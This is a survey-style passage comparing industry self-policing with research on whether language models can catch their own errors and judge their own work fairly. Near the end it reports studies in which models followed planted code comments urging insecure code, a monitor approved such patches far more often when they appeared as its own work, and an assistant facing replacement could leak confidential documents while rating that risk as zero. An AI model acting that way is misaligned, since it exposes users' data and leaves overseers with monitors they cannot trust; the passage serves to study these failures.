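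The test also covered only the last check on a finished plane, whereas the FAA had missed the danger of MCAS earlier, when it approved the design. The agency has been more cautious about designs. When it approved a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other novel or safety-critical parts.

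### Voluntary codes in chemicals and nuclear power

Sometimes an industry writes its own rules and checks whether its members follow them. The US chemical industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to reduce pollution and improve safety. For about the first decade, the code required no outside verification, and the association did not expel members for breaking it.

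King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation code, with those of companies that had not. Members tended to pollute more than nonmembers in the same line of business, and after joining they improved no faster, or by some measures more slowly. The code may have attracted polluters because membership made them look better at little cost. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

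Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. But their *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and is impossible to hide, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

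The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a much better reputation, and some proposals for an AI industry standards body use it as a model. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and all of them belong to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. The team knows what a well-run control room looks like, and most of its members have no stake in flattering the plant.

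Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* why operators take these visits seriously. INPO reveals the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets premiums. Above all, each operator depends on the rest, because another serious accident could turn the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole. US law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

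INPO's influence depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, as well as on peer pressure. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the top executives left.

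The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But every US operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were for Responsible Care. Over the same years, the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience with their reactors. INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which probably makes staff more candid with inspectors but makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's work.

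### When self-policing firms improve

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have studied a scheme in which firms own up to their violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers to reduce or waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. Disclosure makes financial sense when

$$D < q \times F$$

where $D$ is the total cost of disclosing the violation and fixing it, $q$ is the chance that the regulator would find it anyway, and $F$ is the total cost of being caught. Suppose it costs $100,000 to disclose and fix a violation and $1 million to be caught. A firm that thinks only of money will hide the violation if the chance of discovery is 5%, because the expected cost is $50,000. At 20% the expected cost is $200,000, and the firm will confess. The numbers are invented, but they show why leniency achieves little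 unless someone is also inspecting.

Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if the regulator had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these facilities, and the results suggest that this trust was justified. But the facilities volunteered, so some may have been planning to improve anyway.

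A firm's promise to police itself is, on its own, limited evidence that it will. For *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted the threat to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to change, were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

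The inequality also helps explain the other cases. German banks could expect to get away with low estimates for years, so $q$ was small. At Boeing, $D$ was large, because drawing attention to MCAS could have led to expensive pilot training. A regulator can raise $q$ by measuring the outcome itself, as the Chinese government did with air pollution, and can raise $F$ with larger penalties. But the inequality applies only to faults the firm already knows about, so it doesn't cover the hole at Davis-Besse.

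## Can a language model find and correct its own mistakes?

When a language model checks its own answer, the main risk is that it will fail to detect a mistake. The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse went unrepaired for the same reason: nobody had noticed it. No fee or launch date biases the model's check, so its value depends mainly on whether the model can tell a wrong answer from a right one.

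Self-correction is a model's attempt to find and repair errors in its own answer. Usually, the model answers a question, is prompted to look for problems in its answer, and is then prompted to answer again using that critique. Some versions skip the written critique or repeat the process several times. The model's weights don't change.

How much a model can improve its answer by critiquing and revising it depends on the information available for the critique. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its first answer and the knowledge that produced it. A tool can add information, for example by running a program the model has written and returning the error message. A user can also hint that the answer is wrong by asking "Are you sure?" This helps if the user knows the right answer, but it gives the model no information if the user asks the same question after every answer.

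### Why checking can be easier than answering

Self-correction relies on mistakes being easier to recognise than to avoid. This is true of some problems. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Finding the combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. The paper also mentions questions that ask for a list, such as politicians born in New York, because a model can check each name separately.

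For some questions, a model has no easy way to check its answer. If it misremembers the date of a battle, it has only the same memory to check the date against. Researchers disagree about how well models check simple facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) presents evidence that models are better at checking facts than producing them, but it also cites an earlier study that found no such difference for one model.

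Results in mathematics are more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded each step of their own solutions to difficult problems, and they graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same score on both, so these models must have caught some of their own mistakes. Checking proofs may also take less ability than writing them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller models came within about 10% of the leading models' accuracy at checking proofs.

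However, an easy check only helps if the model carries it out. *MathConstraint* (2026) describes models that correctly declared a puzzle solvable and then submitted solutions that broke its rules.

The check also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 answers right and then decides which to accept. If it accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it keeps 54 right and 20 wrong, so 73% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 90% of both, it keeps 54 right and 36 wrong, which is still 60%. The second check has achieved nothing except to throw away ten answers. In general,

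$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers the model accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. For a given $p$, only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters, so being stricter does not help if the model rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

Models tend to be too confident in their work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared coding agents' estimates of their chance of success with their actual success rates. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%, and all three overestimated their chances. A developer can compensate for overconfidence by raising the confidence threshold for accepting work, but only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

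Revision carries a further risk, since the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. At 60% accuracy, revision pays off only if $R$ is more than 1.5 times $H$. At 95% accuracy, $R$ has to be more than 19 times $H$, so a better model has less to gain from revision and more to lose.

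Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of self-correction depends on a model's initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B each corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but on different tests. The smaller model had initially answered only 17% of a set of school maths problems correctly, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model had initially answered 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points even though it changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

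### The early negative results

By 2023 several research groups had reported that models could improve their reasoning by criticising it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the improvement disappeared under fairer conditions. After one round of unaided revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4 did better, but its accuracy on school maths problems still fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second.

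Some earlier studies used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Stopping at right answers sets $H$ to zero, so revision can't lower the score. On a multiple-choice question, continuing the loop also reveals that the last answer was wrong, so the model can try one of the remaining options. This method isn't useful in practice because it requires already knowing the answer that the model is asked to find.

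In another study, the model had to write text containing certain words, and it was given poor instructions at first and better ones during revision. With those prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Having a model check and revise its answers also uses extra computation, which could go towards generating new answers instead. On school maths problems, three copies of a model that debated over two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, which used as many responses as the debate, reached 88.2%.

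Kamoi and colleagues found similar flaws across the research published up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown a model reliably correcting itself when the feedback came only from prompting that model, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Models could often fix a mistake once they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was finding it.

### The self-correction blind spot

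A model may miss a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If the model corrects the user but continues past the same error in its own answer, it must have had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it.

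Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the error, but only 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own answer, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%, on tests that ranged from simple sums to multi-step maths.

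When Tsui added "Wait" after the error and let the models continue, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. On school maths problems, their average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% they reached when the error came from the user.

The likely cause of this blind spot is training data. The examples developers use to teach a model to follow instructions mostly show polished answers, with hardly any words like "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, learn from text full of such words, and Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot.

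The headline figures come from planted errors, and models' natural errors are much harder to fix. When Tsui presented three small models' natural errors as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. Moving an answer to a fresh conversation would therefore probably fix few of these models' mistakes. The experiment also cannot show whether "Wait" leads models to change right answers to wrong ones, because every example contained an error.

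Models can sometimes correct even planted errors, so the blind spot is not universal. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered models' working partway through a problem. A range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often recovered within the same answer.

Models sometimes recovered from an error without mentioning it, which helps to explain a later result. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false claim in an agent's reasoning and asked the agent to audit its work. They then showed it the same claim labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared in its own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the claim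 was labelled as a memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%. Each test had only about 30 problems, chosen because the agent had at first failed to correct the claim.

The final answers changed much less, because the agents often worked out the right result without pointing out the mistake. The apparently low detection rate was therefore partly a low reporting rate, even though the agents had no incentive to hide anything. This matters to anyone who reads an agent's record to find out where it went wrong. Urging the model to doubt itself did not help much either. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 17% of cases after an ordinary audit request, but in only 3% after a warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

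But labels can also affect answers. In a separate test on maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B used a false claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source.

### How far the early results still hold

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on unaided revision. It tested five models on difficult reasoning tasks, expert-level exam questions, word games and logic puzzles in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns are shares of all the questions.

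| Model and task | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert exam questions | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
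| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Revision improved the five models' average results on every test, so unaided revision no longer generally makes reasoning worse. But the gains were large and consistent only on the logic puzzles, where a model can check a solution one condition at a time. Across the reasoning tasks, gains were also larger where answers were easier to check. On the exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a fifth of its answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but gained only 1.2 points overall.

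Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they have less room to improve, or because they already correct themselves while reasoning. They compared revision with a single first answer, not with a vote among several answers, so they haven't answered Huang and colleagues' objection about the computation the loop requires.

Smaller open models still do badly at revising their own answers on some tasks. Zhang tested 29 of them and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. These counts are approximate because the models ran under varying settings and Zhang could not match every result to its original records.

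Revising only some answers may work better. Zhang trained a filter to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On the reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, whereas using the filter raised it to 86.0%. But the filter sometimes blocked useful revisions, and Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

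Reasoning models often seem to check themselves as they work, with phrases such as "let me re-evaluate". Much of this checking makes no difference to the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after they first reached a possible answer, and found that over 90% of their reflections confirmed that answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. This is consistent with Tsui's result, since a model may correct an obvious planted error and still approve a subtle one of its own.

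d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied more than a million pieces of reasoning from small models during training. The models changed their approach partway through in only about 6% of cases, and this usually went with lower accuracy. But when the researchers prompted a model to reconsider after an answer it had been uncertain about, accuracy improved, by 8.4 points on one maths test. Like Zhang's filter, this worked by concentrating revision where the first answer was more likely to be wrong.

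### "Are you sure?"

Challenging every answer can seriously harm the performance of even strong models. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!".

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, because it corrected 6 mistakes but abandoned 72 right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed after that question, but fell from 131 to 49 after "You are wrong!" Gemini 3 Pro's score changed little in either case, going from 169 to 174 after the question and to 166 after the statement. Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training on human preferences teaches some models to defer to the user.

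*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how a Qwen model and a Llama model responded to pushback. It made them change 42% and 43% of their right answers to wrong ones, but they corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers.

The wording may help explain why "Wait" helped so much in Tsui's experiment while "Are you sure?" did so much harm here, but the mix of right and wrong answers also matters. Tsui's models always had an error to find, whereas GPT-5.2 was right about two-thirds of the time before the challenge. A prompt that makes a model change its answer more often will look excellent if researchers test it only on mistakes. Zhang compared five ways of asking for a revision and found that a neutral request did the least damage, while more forceful ones introduced more errors than they corrected.

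### Tests and proof checkers

A software test gives the model information that does not depend on its own assessment of its work. The program either produces the expected result or fails, and a failure often shows where to look for the mistake. Re-measuring pollution in Gujarat was similar, because a second reading could contradict the auditor's.

But a model that writes both the program and its test may misunderstand the task in the same way both times. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the program for ordinary lists, test it on an ordinary list and conclude that the bug is gone.

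Tao and colleagues had one agent write tests and another use them to fix bugs in real software. The repairing agent could not change the tests to make them easier to pass. The researchers then used hidden tests to check whether each fix worked. Without generated tests, an agent based on a Qwen model fixed 61.2% of the bugs. Compared with that baseline, the rate fell to 57.3% when the same Qwen model wrote the tests and rose to 65.3% when the stronger GPT-5.6-sol wrote them.

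A good test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one, but only 22% of the Qwen tests did both. After further training this rose to 62%, and the full system, which included a repair agent that had also had extra training, fixed 72.6% of the bugs.

Passing a generated test is useful evidence that a fix is correct, but it isn't proof. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment with older models in which 50 of 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o passed generated tests but failed hidden ones.

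Proof checkers are stricter than tests because they accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A proof can cover every possible case, while a test covers only the cases its author thought of. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good check should be accurate, use few resources and be hard to fool, even for a model trained to get past it. It says that proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet these criteria. Human raters and model judges fall short, because a model trained for long enough to please them finds wrong answers that they accept.

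*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a recent use of this approach. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run, so a mistake in it can introduce faults into correct software. Coding agents built two systems in which some parts were proven correct and others issued a certificate with each result, an argument that another program could check. When testing exposed a defect or the checker rejected a certificate, repair agents received a record of what had gone wrong. They fixed every defect found in testing and eliminated every rejection.

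The qualification "that the testing had found" matters because the unproven parts of the systems could contain faults that no test exposed. A proof checker also cannot verify that the statement it checks is the one people care about. If a model sets out to prove that a program sorts a list, but the formal statement does not require the program to keep every item, a program that deletes the whole list could pass.

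Models do not always correct their mistakes, even when they receive accurate feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tested models on tasks with strict rules about how to use software tools, and gave them detailed feedback whenever they broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, the best result of any model, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

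## Do models judge their own work too kindly?

Tests and proof checkers help only when a program can decide whether a result is right. For most other work, such as a summary or medical advice, developers often ask a language model to give a score or choose the better of two answers. This judge is often the same model that did the work. Developers use model judges to rank models, to reward good answers during training and to approve or block an agent's actions.

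Two biases can make a model too lenient when it judges its own work. Self-preference is the tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality, and it can appear even when the model hasn't been told which outputs are its own. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### Telling merit from bias

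A model that often prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated itself. Without the panel, Qwen would have looked slightly biased, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

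Chen and colleagues treat the panel's verdicts as "gold judgments", which stand in for true quality, and measure self-preference as

$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

where $w_{\text{self}}$ is how often the judge chooses its own answer and $w_{\text{gold}}$ is how often the gold judges choose it. For Qwen2.5-72B the result is −2.2 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a far smaller model, it was +41.7 points. The measure is only as good as the panel, which agreed with human raters on 74% of 100 test pairs.

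Researchers can do without a panel by using tasks with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions or programming problems with tests. But these tasks differ from the open-ended work for which people most need a judge.

A third approach is statistical. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models and had the same models rate them. For each judge, they estimated how closely its scores followed the human ones, how lenient it was overall, and how much extra it gave its own answers. In one illustration, people rate both answers 0.5, but the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40, a bias of 0.25.

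The real biases were much smaller, at around 0.02. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Because average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, a bias of that size could still change which model ranked higher.

### Some models mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. For comparison, it also judged pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The researchers counted a choice only if the model made the same one with the answers in reverse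 order.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs and the target answer in 43% of the comparison pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, choosing its own in 19% of pairs and the target answer in 42% of the comparison pairs. But the matching was rough, because GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points about half the time.

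A judge can also look biased when a question is too hard for it, because it may choose its own wrong answer only because it cannot judge anyone's answer well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but these made up 89.6% of the total self-preference, weighted by probability, so most of the measured effect survived.

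This problem may help explain why researchers disagree about whether stronger models are fairer judges. Chen and colleagues found much less bias in larger models. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested five models on reading questions. They found that the larger ones were more accurate judges overall but did especially badly when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, when its true rate was 66%. But the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly the hardest ones, and errors on those may be hard for any judge to spot.

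### Checklists and model families

Many evaluations now use rubrics, which are lists of specific requirements that a judge marks as met or not met. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether 12 models still favoured their own work when the requirements were ones a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test.

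They looked at requirements that an answer had failed and counted how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own failures by its error rate on unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. They calculated a second ratio for failures by other models in the judge's family (related models from the same developer). The table shows results for the code tests.

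| Judge | Verdicts correct | Ratio for own failures | Ratio for family's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, so its ratio of 20 partly reflects how rarely it passed other models' faulty code. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot than other models'. To test for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often the 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero in the easiest.

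GPT-5 may have misunderstood a problem the same way when solving it and when judging the solution, just as an agent that writes the tests for its own program can repeat its mistake in the tests. These ratios therefore do not show that it was favouring its own work as a person might. On the simpler text requirements, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few were statistically significant.

Subjective rubrics allowed more bias in some cases. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama models scored themselves more strictly than they scored others. Self-preference was stronger on rubrics about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. There was no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five models, one of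 them from OpenAI. This probably made GPT-5's bias look smaller than it was.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found family bias when they compared judges' scores with human ratings. GPT and Claude judges gave extra credit to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A developer therefore cannot assume that replacing the judge with an older or smaller version of the same model will remove self-preference.

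### Do judges recognise their own writing?

The best-known explanation of self-preference is that it comes partly from models recognising their own text. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which found that leading models could recognise their own text and tended to prefer it. According to the summary of the study in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), models that were better at recognising their text were also more biased, and further training increased both. Both Chen and colleagues and Spiliopoulou and colleagues later objected that the study's measure of preference did not separate bias from quality.

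Self-recognition is hard to measure because models tend to claim whichever text they think is better, as St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. Models recognised their own text well when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one, apparently because they claimed the stronger model's text. When models had to choose between two texts, their accuracy at recognising their own closely tracked how often they rated it as better. Recognition and preference could therefore be correlated even if recognition doesn't cause the preference.

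But quality doesn't explain everything. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that most models would still recognise their own text more often than chance when the other text came from an equally capable model. They also trained three models to recognise their own writing and then had them rank answers in AlpacaEval, a common test of how well models follow instructions. After one form of this training, GPT-oss-20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average and a Qwen model moved its own up by 0.45, while a small Llama model mostly moved its own down. When the researchers instead trained GPT-oss-20B to claim Qwen's writing as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places.

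This is the best evidence that a belief about authorship can change a judgment. However, the effect was largest when the training closely resembled the judging task. A model that has learned to pick a certain kind of text as its own may pick the same kind when asked which text is better.

Another theory is that judges favour familiar wording. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, or low in perplexity, and judges may score predictable text more highly whoever wrote it. Length could matter too, if judges like long answers and the model writes them. Pombal and colleagues tested all three explanations:

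- **Familiar wording.** When they compared only the most predictable texts, the average ratio for own failures on code was still 1.48.
- **Length.** Self-preference increased with the length of the answer on code and medical conversations, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. But when Spiliopoulou and colleagues allowed for length, their estimates of bias hardly changed.
- **Recognition.** The ratio on code was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

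The last result favours recognition as the explanation, but it has the weakness that St. Amand and colleagues identified. A judge that wrongly thinks a program is good is more likely both to claim it as its own and to pass it.

### How much hiding the author helps

If models favour their own answers partly because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and were less likely to choose them when the answers were wrong. The same edits had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so the bias probably didn't fall just because the edits made the answers worse.

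Next, Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer, so both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to remove the remaining clues to authorship, but self-recognition and self-preference both increased. Because the answers now differed little in style, the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with. Hiding the author cannot remove this kind of self-preference, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is true.

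Chen and colleagues had more success with a similar method. When a third model rewrote both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The results probably differ because the tasks differ. Mahbub and Feng's questions each had one right answer, and they measured the bias where the judge had chosen a wrong one. Chen and colleagues used open-ended requests, where two answers can both be good and style has more influence.

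Hiding authorship does not always reduce models' bias towards their own answers. According to *UDA* (2025), large models showed less of this bias when told who had written each answer, while small models showed more.

Asking a model to judge fairly may achieve little. Barzdukas and colleagues reminded Llama-3.1-8B about self-preference while it compared news summaries, and this corrected none of its biased votes. They then tried steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. One version mainly made the model vote against its own summaries. It corrected 97% of the biased votes but also reversed about 90% of the votes in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary.

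Changing the judging procedure is less drastic. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. In models that had shown a large bias, this reduced it by an average of 31.5%.

### The same action in a different part of the conversation

In most of these experiments, the judge saw each answer as something a user had supplied. In a March 2026 study of self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues kept the work the same and changed where it appeared. The model rated the work in the same response as the work itself (same-turn), in its next response (previous-turn) and, as a baseline, in a new conversation where the work was in a user's message (fresh-context).

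The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its main tests involved work that agents already do:

- **Code correctness.** Models wrote patches, or small changes to a program, for real software problems from a collection called SWE-bench. They rated the patches from 0 to 10, and software tests showed which ones worked.
- **Code risk.** The researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked for a risk rating or a decision on whether to approve the patch.
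- **Computer use.** One dataset had 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In another, an AI assistant facing replacement could leak confidential documents by email.

They also used simpler multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

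The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that when comparing a working patch with a faulty one, the model rated them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, 8% in the previous-turn format and 11% in the same-turn format. Adding the same amount to every rating would not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. It fell because the model raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones.

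The consequences were worse for unsafe code, where in one setting a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. As with the self-correction blind spot, the model could evidently recognise the problem but missed it when the work was its own.

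### Why saying "you wrote this" changes little

In tests by Khullar and colleagues, the bias depended much more on where the work appeared in the conversation than on what the model was told about who had produced it. When they kept a patch in the user's message and told the model that it had written the patch, its average rating typically stayed within half a point of the rating for a patch attributed to another model.

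However, the bias was strongest only when the content appeared in the model's side of the conversation and the model had generated it. When the researchers put another model's patch there, the bias was much weaker and often disappeared. This suggests that the model recognises its own work in some way, even though telling it explicitly that it wrote the work has little effect.

There were exceptions. Some ratings in the computer-use scenarios became more lenient even though the judge had not generated the actions. On a set of ethical dilemmas with fixed responses, seven of the ten models became harsher on average when the response appeared to be their own.

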